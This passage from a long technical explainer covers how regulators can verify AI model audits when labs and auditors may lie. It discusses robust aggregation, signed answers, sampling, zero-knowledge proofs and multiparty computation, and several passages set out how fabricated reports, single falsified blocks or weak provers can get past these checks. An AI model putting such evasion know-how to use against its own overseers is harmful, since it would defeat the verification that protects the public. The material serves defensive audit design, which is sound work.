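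Even when 19 of the 39 auditors (49%) were fabricators, AUDITOPUS never passed a model with a gap of 0.148 or more. It was much less reliable near the limit. With 19 fabricators, a model with a gap of 0.063 passed in 20% of runs, and one with a gap of 0.060 passed in all of them. The model with the 0.060 gap passed only half the time when every auditor was honest, because honest samples also vary by chance and are given less weight as a result.

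These results assume that the fabricators all work for the lab but do not share data or strategies with one another. This is a generous assumption, since the lab could easily coordinate them. The results also depend on the fabricators changing their numbers repeatedly, which is how the defence catches them. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent liars can evade this kind of check, but argue that such liars could not adapt to cancel out the honest reports.

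However, the fabricators in the 22-auditor example did not need to adapt. If they reported 300 unflagged comments about Muslims in every round, their suspicion score would fall towards zero as their history grew. An honest auditor's largest chance deviation is usually above 1, which cuts its report to less than a quarter of its full weight. The fabricators' reports would therefore count for more than the honest auditors' reports.

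### Why statistics cannot settle an even split

Suppose four auditors test a model that is allowed to fail on at most 1% of prompts. A and B report a failure rate of 3%, while C and D report 0.5%. The true rate could be 3%, with C and D lying, or 0.5%, with A and B lying. The four reports are the same in either case, so any fixed rule for combining them gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

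Even a random rule that rejects the model with probability r is wrong with probability 1 − r in the first case and r in the second, so its chance of error is at least 1/2 in one of them. Larger samples and longer histories do not help, because each pair can supply as much data as it likes to fit its own version.

If dishonest auditors outnumber honest ones, they decide the outcome under a majority rule. In the AUDITOPUS experiments, the final verdict is the median of the auditors' estimates, and every fabricator submits 0. When most auditors are fabricators, the median is 0 and every model passes.

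To settle an even split, the regulator needs evidence that a liar cannot produce as easily as an honest auditor can.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Five measures can provide such evidence or make lying harder, but most work less well, or not at all, if the lab helps the auditor lie.

| Measure | If an auditor cheats alone | If the lab and the auditor collude |
|---|---|---|
| The lab signs the model's answers | Exposes invented answers | Fails, because the lab can sign false answers |
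| The auditor commits to its tests in advance | Prevents it from dropping tests after seeing the answers | Fails, because the auditor can choose easy tests or leak them |
| Someone else assigns auditors at random | Makes a dishonest auditor harder to place | Makes an accomplice less likely, unless the lab recruits one after the draw |
| Someone else re-runs a sample of tests | Exposes false results | Fails unless the re-run provably uses the committed model |
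| The tests come from outside the group | Takes away the auditor's choice of tests | Still works if the lab has fixed its model and nobody could predict the tests |

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) shows how a model provider could sign each answer without redesigning its service. The signature covers hashes of both the question and the answer. An auditor who claims the model answered 500 prompts safely would have to produce 500 of these signatures, which the auditor cannot forge. Anyone who receives the prompts and answers can also rescore them.

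The auditor could still ask 5,000 questions and submit only the 500 best answers. To prevent this, it can publish a commitment to its list of questions before asking any. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) has another solution for audits in which an AI agent examines a company's files. Both sides keep a running hash of every message they exchange and sign the final value. If either side later removes a message, the hash no longer matches.

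None of this helps if both signers are dishonest. As Guan explains, a signature does not prove which model produced an answer, and a malicious signer can sign anything. A lab that wants to help its auditor can sign 500 safe answers that no model produced.

An honest auditor may also face a lab that refuses to sign its answers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor and a notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the lab's server. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the auditor can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. As long as the notary does not conspire with the auditor, this proves that the answers came from the lab's server, though the server may have been running the wrong model.

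*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using a lottery to get tests from outside the group. The participants first fix the model, the scoring rules, and a public program that generates test cases from random numbers, which a later lottery draw supplies. Anyone can then reproduce the tests, but neither the lab nor the auditor could have known them in advance. The paper notes that anyone able to rig the lottery could normally profit from it more directly.

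The drawback is that the tests are synthetic. Let τ be the largest difference between any event's probability among generated cases and its probability among real ones. A failure rate measured on generated cases can then differ from the real rate by up to τ. The error can be much larger for small groups. If a group makes up a share β of the generated cases, the error in its failure rate is at most 2τ/(β − τ), which is 50 percentage points when τ = 0.02 and β = 0.10.

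### Random assignment and repeat tests

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested a reform on half of 473 industrial plants. These plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated measurements on unannounced visits, with a known probability of 20%. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

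Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants reduced their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The changes were all introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

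Random assignment would help less in AI if the pool of auditors is small. Suppose a lab has accomplices at 3 of 10 accredited firms. If it chooses its own two auditors, both can be accomplices. A random draw produces two accomplices only one time in 15, but it produces at least one about 53% of the time. One accomplice is enough to give a dishonest lab a majority.

Repeat tests are effective against an auditor acting alone. An auditor that reports 10 failures out of 1,000 tests instead of 30 must falsify 20 results. Someone who repeats 140 randomly chosen tests has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the falsified results. The agency in Gujarat could take its own samples, but an AI model usually runs on the lab's computers, so a lab that colludes with the auditor can give the same false answers the second time.

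### Checking a claimed score from a few samples

If the lab does most of the testing itself, an auditor can check the result with much less work. Couteau and colleagues analyse protocols of this kind, called interactive proofs. In the simplest version:

1. The participants draw a list of tests, say 10,000, for a model that is already fixed.
2. The lab runs them all, reports every result, and claims a score of 72%.
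3. The auditor picks some of the results at random and repeats those tests.

If the true score on this list is 70%, at least 200 of the reported results must be false. Each check then has at least a 2% chance of finding one, so 149 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor working alone would need roughly 5,600 tests to tell a true score of 70% from one of 72% with a 5% risk of error either way.

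To detect a discrepancy of size g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g checks and the lab needs on the order of 1/g² tests. Couteau and colleagues prove that these requirements are the best possible, apart from constant factors. The method saves little when failures are rare, because an auditor can show that a failure rate is below 1% by running 299 tests of its own without a failure.

Honest disagreements over scoring limit what the auditor can detect. Suppose the lab and the auditor score a share κ of the answers differently. An honest lab then has a mismatch rate of up to κ, while a lab whose claimed score is off by g has a rate of at least g − κ. The auditor can tell the two apart only if g exceeds 2κ. If they disagree on 1% of answers, the auditor cannot reliably detect a discrepancy of 2 percentage points.

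Because checking takes so little work, the regulator does not need an honest majority of auditors. It can run 149 checks itself, or let a competitor or a university run them. If one honest checker finds a false result, they can name the test so that others can repeat it.

This depends on three conditions. First, the lab must report all the results before it learns which ones a checker will pick, but a dishonest auditor might tell it early. Second, the checker must be able to query the same model that the lab tested. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model is fixed, so in practice the lab would have to commit to it and prove that each checked answer came from it. Third, the checkers need a list of tests they can trust. If the audit uses real people's data instead of generated cases, someone has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, and auditors who share one collection must trust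 whoever gathered it.

### Grading an auditor's independence

A regulator can also ask how easily someone could have influenced an auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Control.** An organisation that reviews itself gets 0. An outside firm that the lab hires and pays gets 2. A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, gets 3.
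- **Shared technology.** An AI auditor built on the same model and tools as the system under audit gets 0. One that shares no learned component with it, and reads its data independently, gets 3.
- **Evidence.** The system's own account of what it did gets 0, and ordinary logs that the provider controls get 1. Signed records in a log with outside witnesses get 2. A 3 requires proof that the records were genuine when the system created them, for example from secure hardware.

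The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by the regulator gets 0 if it uses the lab's own model to examine the lab's unverified account.

Shared technology matters because honest auditors can make the same mistakes. If n auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.44. Four audit firms that score answers with the same AI model may therefore add little to one another's work. If the lab supplies that model, it can influence all four.

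Audits with the same overall grade can differ widely. In calculations based on assumed probabilities, not measurements, Ghanem and Al-Bander found that audits with a grade of 1 would uncover and report between 0% and 51.6% of the faults in their worst-covered category. A regulator should therefore ask for all three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. An auditor who submitted only 500 of 5,000 answers would then have to disclose the omission or lie about it.

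The grades don't account for collusion outside the relationships they measure. For example, an auditor appointed by the regulator would keep its grade of 3 for control even if the lab were secretly paying it.

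## Can a lab prove an audit result without revealing the model?

A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove the score of the model it committed to without revealing the weights. A regulator that cannot rely on the auditors can then check the proof instead of rerunning the tests, which would require access to the model. If the proof passes the regulator's check, the score is correct, except with negligible probability, even if the lab and all the auditors are dishonest.

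### From a neural network to a provable statement

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (its activations) by a table of weights and then applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The lab has to prove that it did every step correctly, from the prompt to the score.

Models calculate with decimals, but proof systems use whole numbers, modulo a large prime. The lab therefore multiplies every number by a fixed scale, say 1,000, and rounds it. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the lab then has to divide by 1,000 and round again. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, prove this step with an equation. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the lab supplies a remainder r such that

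2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 253,700 and c = 1,000, this becomes 508,400 = 508,000 + 400, so b is 254. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of always rounding down improved the accuracy of their trained models by up to 11%.

Most of a model's computation consists of adding up products of weights and activations. For example, with weights 3 and 1 and activations 2 and 5, the sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. A protocol called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms.

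1. The lab commits to both lists and claims that the sum is 11.
2. It draws a straight line through each list. The line 3 − 2t gives the weights at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line 2 + 3t gives the activations. The lab multiplies the two lines and sends the verifier the product, g(t) = 6 + 5t − 6t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 5 = 11.
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 4, and calculates g(4) = −70. The lab opens its commitments at that point, which gives −5 for the weights and 14 for the activations. Their product is −70, so the claim holds.

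A lab that claimed a sum of 12 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 6t − 6t², which gives −66 at t = 4. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, and a real system picks t from about 2²⁵⁵ possible values. For longer lists, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The polynomials and commitments would leak a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers.

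The lab must not know t in advance. If a corrupt auditor revealed t to the lab, the lab could produce a false proof whose record looked genuine. In a proof meant for outsiders, the lab therefore has to derive t from a hash of everything it has sent so far, because it cannot usefully control the hash's output.

Non-linear functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the verifier makes a table of every permitted pair of input and output, and the lab proves that each pair it used is in the table. A random number r first combines each pair into a single value, input + r × output. The lab then shows that, for another random number β,

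sum over the pairs used of 1/(β + value) = sum over the table of count/(β + value)

where "count" is how often the lab used that entry. If the lab used a pair that is not in the table, the left side contains a fraction with no counterpart on the right, and the two sides will almost certainly differ. The verifier has to make the table itself, because a lab that could choose the table could choose the function.

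The verifier starts from the claimed score and works backwards through the layers. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about its weights and a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. At the end, the verifier checks the first layer's input against the prompt and the weights against the commitment the lab published before the audit.

### What the verifier learns

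In the system *zkLLMPoT* describes, the verifier learns the score and knows the prompts, the scoring function, the scale used for rounding and the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers). It learns nothing else about the weights, the activations or the training data. This requires adding a random number to every commitment. Without it, an auditor who suspected what a row of weights contained could recalculate the commitment and confirm the guess, because rounded weights have few possible values.

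The score itself can reveal sensitive information. For example, an auditor might ask how well the model predicts a particular text, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the lab trained on that text. The lab and the regulator should therefore agree beforehand on which scores the lab will prove.

A regulator should also check that a product sold as "ZK" hides anything, because people in cryptocurrency often use the term for any short proof of a computation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

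### ZkAudit: proving how the lab trained the model

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an early system for such audits, ZkAudit, which works in two stages. In the first, the lab commits to its training data, trains the model and publishes a commitment to the finished weights, with a proof that they resulted from training on that data. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the training data, so the lab cannot manipulate that order. In the second, an auditor sends the lab any function of the data and weights, and the lab publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. The function could check, for example, whether the training data contain a copyrighted work, or whether a social media platform's recommendation model suppresses certain posts.

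Anyone can check these proofs later without the lab's help. One version of ZkAudit relies on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no such parameters, so it doesn't depend on an honest majority either.

The audits cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier, but these models are tiny by current standards. For a model with about 3.5 million parameters (weights), proving one training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the numbers. Checking the proof took 10 milliseconds.

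ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that proofs of training generally reveal the training method too, which is often a trade secret. ZkAudit also cannot detect poisoned data, meaning data that someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave. A lab that commits to poisoned data can truthfully prove that it trained on them.

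### zkLLMPoT: proving only the result

Proving the training of a large language model this way is out of reach, because every step adds to the work. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a network of 10 million parameters. Its own design leaves training out and proves only how well the finished model does:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring function and a range of acceptable scores.
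2. The lab commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the lab.
4. The lab runs the model on them and proves that the score is in the range.

This order keeps the tests fresh. By default, the score measures how well the model predicts the next word, but the auditor can choose a different score, such as the performance gap between two groups of texts or the probability the model assigns to a refusal.

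Generating a proof on one graphics processor (GPU) took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verifying a proof took less than half a second. At these rates, proving the results of 299 tests on the largest model would take about 11 hours on one GPU, or less than ten minutes on a hundred. The regulator could check all the proofs in under three minutes.

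These figures leave out several things:

- The lab first has to commit to the weights, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and roughly half an hour at 13 billion parameters. It does this once per model.
- Nobody timed a complete audit. The proving times are sums of separate measurements and estimates for the main operations, using made-up numbers of the right size.
- They cover one pass over 512 tokens. Longer texts take more time.
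- The GPU was doing nothing else. When other users shared it, the same work took up to 70 times as long.

The chatbot audit in the running example also involves more than scoring a given text, because the model has to write an answer and the scoring code has to decide whether the answer is dangerous. If another AI model makes that decision, the lab has to either prove that model's computation as well or show the answers to the auditor, who then scores them.

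The threat model assumes that the auditor honestly reports whether the proof is valid. A regulator can avoid this assumption by verifying the proof itself, but it must still trust whoever chose the texts.

### Where the time goes

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran six proof systems to find out why proofs take so long. Proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer. At 2,048 tokens, proving one layer took 48 seconds, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers.

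GPUs are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a common fine-tuning method on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the associated data take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the system has to process one layer at a time.

The slowest part of the work varies with the system and the length of the text. In the 7-billion-parameter test, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (36%) at 1,024 tokens, while recalculating the model in whole numbers took the largest share (44%) at 2,048. In the fine-tuning tests, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, but the time for intermediate values rose from 6 seconds to 55. Reusing work on the weights therefore helps most with short prompts, and long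 answers need faster methods for the intermediate values.

GPU memory is a hard limit. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished in about five and a half minutes on an 80-gigabyte one.

Proofs are getting faster. Xia and colleagues cite a report by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. That is about 20 times as fast per token as a 2024 academic system running a model less than half the size. Delays also matter less in an audit than when a customer is waiting for an answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, while sampling suits continuous monitoring of a busy service.

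### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes only the statement that the lab and the regulator chose. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture and size of a large model but picks weights that make it compute no more than a much smaller model would. The proof is still valid because the provider did run the weights it committed to. A regulator therefore has to test what a model can do, because a proof that a large model ran doesn't show this.

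The software may also prove less than the protocol is designed to prove. Xia and colleagues tested a version of one public prover that did not tie the values of the model's weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. An auditor using that code would have accepted a score from the wrong model. A regulator therefore needs independent experts to examine the verification software, and should test it with deliberately false proofs.

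The proof applies to the rounded, whole-number copy of the model. If the lab sells a version that calculates with decimals, the two will usually behave almost identically, but the proof does not establish this. The lab could avoid this problem by selling the whole-number version. Xia and colleagues mention evidence that rounding to 12 bits barely changes the output of small language models.

The lab can decline to produce a proof, and no one else can produce one because only the lab has the weights. In that case the lab receives the default verdict of "not certified", as long as the regulator counts every commitment as an attempt.

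### Checking a random sample instead

A lab can avoid most of the work of proving its whole computation by committing to it and proving or revealing only the parts that an auditor later picks at random.

The calculation is the same as for test prompts. If each of k independent checks catches a cheating lab with probability q, the lab gets past all of them with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the probability of detection is

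1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the lab divides its computation into 1,000 blocks and falsifies 100 of them, a check of one random block has probability q = 0.1 of detecting the cheating. Ten checks detect it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the auditor needs 29 checks to reach 95%. If a check exposes a false block only half the time, q drops to 0.05 and the auditor needs 59 checks for the same 95%.

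But a lab may need to falsify only one block. Ten checks would then find it 1% of the time, and the auditor would have to check 950 of the 1,000 blocks to find it 95% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a lab that cuts corners everywhere, for example by running a cheaper model, but badly against one that makes a single well-chosen change. The detection probability plays the same role as the deterrence factor ε, so a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection.

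Two papers from March 2026 apply this idea to AI. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the lab commits to all the model's activations for one answer. The auditor picks one number in the output at random and recalculates it from the weights and activations that feed into it. The auditor then picks one of those activations at random, recalculates it the same way, and continues back to the input. This path connects the answer to the prompt, which the lab cannot change. Checking isolated activations works less well because a different model's activations often look normal in the early layers.

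For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. In the experiments, the test distinguished two closely related models, and several attempts to forge a matching set of activations failed. However, a lab free to invent any activations could falsify just one. In a layer with N activations, a random path hits the false one with probability 1/N, so checking one path cannot guarantee a higher detection rate.

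Checking more paths makes detection more likely but reveals more of the model, because the auditor sees the weights it checks. With N = 4,096, detecting a single false activation with 95% probability takes about 12,300 paths. Those paths would also pass through about 95% of the other positions in that layer, revealing about 95% of its weights. Unless the lab adds zero-knowledge proofs, the method therefore can't both protect the model and catch a small, well-placed change.

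*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights secret by using secure hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It covers both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's data) and the answers the model then gives. During training, the provider splits the work into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and commits to the values at the edges of each block. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and the TEE reruns them and compares the results with the record. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the provider cannot falsify a block without creating a mismatch somewhere in the chain.

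Fine-tuning took 11% to 36% longer for language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the provider had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. Rerunning a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. If a provider skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks had a 99.3% chance of detecting it, but if it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks detected it only half the time. A customer who suspects a particular attack can improve the chance of detecting it by choosing blocks where it would show, such as those that read the training data to detect data poisoning. The provider must not learn which blocks the customer favors before it has committed to everything.

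### Why rounding differences complicate the checks

Rerunning a computation on another machine often gives a slightly different result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. GPUs split large sums among thousands of small processors, and different machines may combine the parts in a different order.

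An auditor who compares a rerun with the record therefore has to allow a margin of error. A margin wide enough to avoid flagging honest labs can also give a dishonest lab room to hide changes. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its answer, and compared them with ordinary rounding errors. With a common 16-bit format, the two often overlapped, so no margin could separate them. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest harmful changes could be distinguished from them.

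They therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers, though AI hardware runs faster with 16 bits or fewer. They note that a provider would have little time to calculate such a change while a customer waits, but do not count on this as a safeguard. For checking training, the 16-bit format was enough because the weight changes an attack required were far larger than the rounding errors.

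Zero-knowledge proofs like those in *zkLLMPoT* avoid the margin, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine. The designs differ in other respects too:

| Design | What a successful check establishes | What stays secret | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | The lab trained the model on the committed data, and the audit function gave the stated result | Weights and data | The cryptography |
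| *zkLLMPoT* | The committed model's score on the chosen texts is in the agreed range | Weights and training data | The cryptography, and whoever chose the texts |
| Random paths | The lab probably did not run a very different model, if its record is genuine | Only the parts that the auditor did not check | The cryptography, and whoever picked the paths |
| AFTUNE | The lab probably did not falsify many blocks | Weights | The cryptography, the TEE, and whoever picked the blocks |

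All four designs let honest participants detect a false claim even when most participants are dishonest. In the two sampling designs, the regulator can guard against leaks by drawing the sample itself after the lab has committed.

### Proofs about frontier training runs

Some laws apply to a model only if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. Regulators rely on the labs to report how much computation they used.

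Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check such claims. Existing systems stop at about 13 billion parameters, and an earlier estimate put the cost of proving an entire frontier run at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. Their design, from June 2026, combines commitments with random challenges:

1. Before training, the lab commits to its data, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure.
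2. During training, it commits to selected intermediate values at every step. Meanwhile, a device that the auditor has attached to the network records hashes of the messages between the lab's machines.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The lab reruns each one and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the procedure leads to the committed values and the recorded messages.

Without the device on the network, a lab could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed, not an integer version of it, and would keep the model's architecture secret.

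For this to work, a rerun has to match the original bit for bit. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, adding numbers in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. That estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs and assumes a simple way of dividing the model among GPUs. If the lab splits individual layers across several GPUs, the existing settings for exact repetition cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The proposed remedy is a custom program for this step, which does not exist yet.

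Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning after the initial training or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, both of which frontier labs increasingly rely on.

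## Can labs and auditors compute a result together without sharing their data?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the auditor, but the lab still sees the tests and can train its next model on them. Auditors may accept this if they can easily write new prompts, but perhaps not if their tests contain patients' records or took experts months to write.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets a lab and an auditor compute a test result without revealing their data to each other. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing language models on secret test sets, describes two simpler arrangements. Either the lab runs the tests and the auditor has to trust it not to keep them, or the auditor runs the model and needs the weights. MPC also helps when several auditors hold private data. For example, ten hospitals may want to know how often a diagnostic model fails across all their patients, but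 none has all the records.

### A small model, computed in pieces

Suppose a chatbot uses a filter to decide which requests to refuse. The filter multiplies the number of suspicious words by 3 and the number of links by 2, adds the results to get a score, and refuses any request that scores 20 or more. The weights 3 and 2 are the lab's secret. The auditor has a secret test, a dangerous request with 4 suspicious words and 2 links. Its score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16, so the filter lets it through.

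The lab and the auditor can calculate this score with SPDZ, the protocol whose authentication codes detect a false failure count. The two parties split every number into two random shares that add up to it.

| Value | Lab's share | Auditor's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight, w | 20 | −17 | 3 |
| Number of suspicious words, x | −9 | 13 | 4 |
| Random number a | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Random number b | 12 | −5 | 7 |
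| Product c = a × b | 31 | 39 | 70 |

Each side sees only its own shares. To add two shared numbers, each side adds its own shares of them, without sending anything. Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums includes terms that combine one side's share with the other's. The participants therefore prepare random triples a, b and c in advance, a technique that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Each side knows only its shares of the numbers in a triple, not the numbers themselves.

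1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x, and announces the results. The lab announces 16 and −21, and the auditor announces −23 and 18. Both now know that d = w − a = −7 and e = x − b = −3.
2. The product they want is w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Each side calculates its share of the first three terms, and the lab adds d × e, which is 21. The lab gets 31 − 84 − 12 + 21 = −44, and the auditor gets 39 + 35 − 18 = 56. Together these make 12, which is 3 × 4.
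3. They multiply the second weight by the number of links in the same way, using a new triple. Say this gives the lab 30 and the auditor −26, which make 4.
4. Each side adds its two shares. The lab has −14 and the auditor has 30, so when they reveal these numbers, they both learn that the score is 16.

The participants can't learn anything about the weight from the announced value d = −7, because any weight would fit some value of a. But they can use each triple only once, because if they hid two weights with the same a, the difference between the announced values would equal the difference between the weights.

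The score can reveal the model's weights. An auditor who tests a request with one suspicious word and no links gets a score equal to the first weight. The participants should therefore keep the score in shares, compare it with 20 inside the computation, and reveal only whether the filter refuses. The comparison takes much more work than the sum, because it depends on the individual digits of the score.

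### Altering a share

Suppose the lab wants the score to be 20. In step 1, it announces 17 instead of 16, so d becomes −6. The multiplication now gives 16 instead of 12, and the score rises to 20. The lab has in effect replaced a weight of 3 with a weight of 4 during the audit.

SPDZ detects this with the same kind of tag that exposes a false failure count. Say that the secret key α is 6, of which the lab holds 2 and the auditor 4. The correct tag on d is 6 × (−7) = −42, of which the lab holds −30 and the auditor −12. Each side multiplies its share of the key by the announced d and subtracts the result from its share of the tag:

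Lab: −30 − 2 × (−6) = −18

Auditor: −12 − 4 × (−6) = 12

The sum is −6, so somebody has changed d. With the true value of −7, the two pieces would have been −16 and 16, which add up to 0.

Checking only the final score would miss the change. The participants calculate the tags along with the values, so using the wrong d gives them a valid tag for the wrong score. In SPDZ, they therefore check every announced number. To save time, they multiply each of these numbers by a random coefficient, add the results and check only the total. They do this before revealing the score, then check the score itself afterwards.

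The tags do not detect whether the lab substituted a different input at the start, such as a weight of 4, so an audit also has to check the lab's input against the commitment to its model, as Arc does. SPDZ offers only security with abort, so the lab can still disconnect after reading the score.

Both sides must trust the source of the triples. If the lab knew that b was 7, it could add the announced e = −3 and get the auditor's number, 4. The participants can prepare triples together, which takes a lot of computation, or get them from an outside dealer. Even with triples ready, every multiplication requires messages. *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ* (Li and Song, 2026) reports that n participants send 4n numbers per multiplication if everyone follows the rules, and 10n or more in some earlier protocols that allow all but one to cheat. For a lab and two auditors, that is 12 numbers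 or at least 30. The paper's protocol is meant to close this gap.

### Finishing without the cheater

When a check fails, SPDZ stops, and with three or more participants it doesn't identify who altered the share. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that identifies every cheater and still finishes the computation, even if most of the computing parties are dishonest.

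In their setting, a client wants to run a model on some data but lacks the computing power, so it splits both among n servers. It gives every server a commitment to each share and an encrypted copy of each share. A helper receives the decryption keys but not the encrypted copies. If a server then announces a false share, the protocol continues as follows:

1. Another server accuses it, and the helper compares the share with the commitment. The servers can update the commitments and encrypted copies as they calculate, so these always match the current shares.
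2. If the accusation is correct, the helper publishes the cheater's decryption key.
3. The other servers decrypt the cheater's share. One of them adds it to its own, and they carry on from the same point.

A server that refuses to reveal its share of the result gains nothing either, because the helper and any honest server can recover it.

This is consistent with Cleve's theorem that no general protocol can be fair when half the participants may cheat. The theorem allows any participants to conspire, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that the helper follows the rules and conspires with no server. If the helper withheld a key, a cheater could block the result. If it shared its keys with one server, the two could decrypt everything.

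Even with an honest helper, the protocol finishes only if at least two servers are honest. If all but one cheat, it aborts, because if the helper opened the cheaters' shares, the remaining server could add its own share and read the client's data. With three servers, the protocol can therefore finish with at most one cheater, which still leaves an honest majority. The guarantee covers a dishonest majority only when there are at least four servers.

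This setting suits audits poorly because Wang and colleagues assume an honest client who owns both the model and the data. In the simplest version, the client also prepares the triples. A lab acting as the client could read the auditor's tests. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the servers prepare the triples themselves. A regulator might then act as the helper, if the lab and the auditors all trusted it not to side with any of them.

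In a test with three servers and a small neural network, the protocol took 0.227 seconds per case, more than 60 times as long as SPDZ (0.0036 seconds). When one server cheated, the whole run took about the same time (0.211 seconds). Recovering the cheater's share took 0.096 seconds, but the two remaining servers then had less work to do.

Wang and colleagues also ran a linear model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Its accuracy was 88.33%, the same as without any protection. With all the servers in one place, each case took 0.077 seconds, compared with about 0.005 seconds for protocols that cannot identify cheaters. With the servers in three different parts of the United States, their protocol was faster, taking 0.11 seconds per case compared with 0.42 for the others. They attribute this to batching, which spreads the network delay over many cases, so the faster time does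 not show that identifying cheaters takes less work. The servers calculated only the weighted sum and the client converted it into a diagnosis, so the servers did not have to do the hardest part of the computation.

### Language models under MPC

Every layer of a language model needs the non-linear functions, which are the harder part, as well as rescaling after multiplications. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) report in *FuseFSS* that these operations took 56% of the time to run BERT, a 2018 language model, in a leading earlier system.

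FuseFSS speeds up these joint computations by using keys that a dealer prepares in advance. It ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a 64-token text in 10.6 seconds. Per token, that is faster than the estimated time for a zero-knowledge proof with the 13-billion-parameter model in *zkLLMPoT*. But the proof holds even if the lab breaks the protocol in any way, while FuseFSS assumes that two servers follow the protocol and do not share what they learn.

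An audit would also take much longer than 10.6 seconds:

- Each run uses up 160 gigabytes of keys. Running 299 test prompts would take about 53 minutes and 48 terabytes of keys, not counting the time to prepare them.
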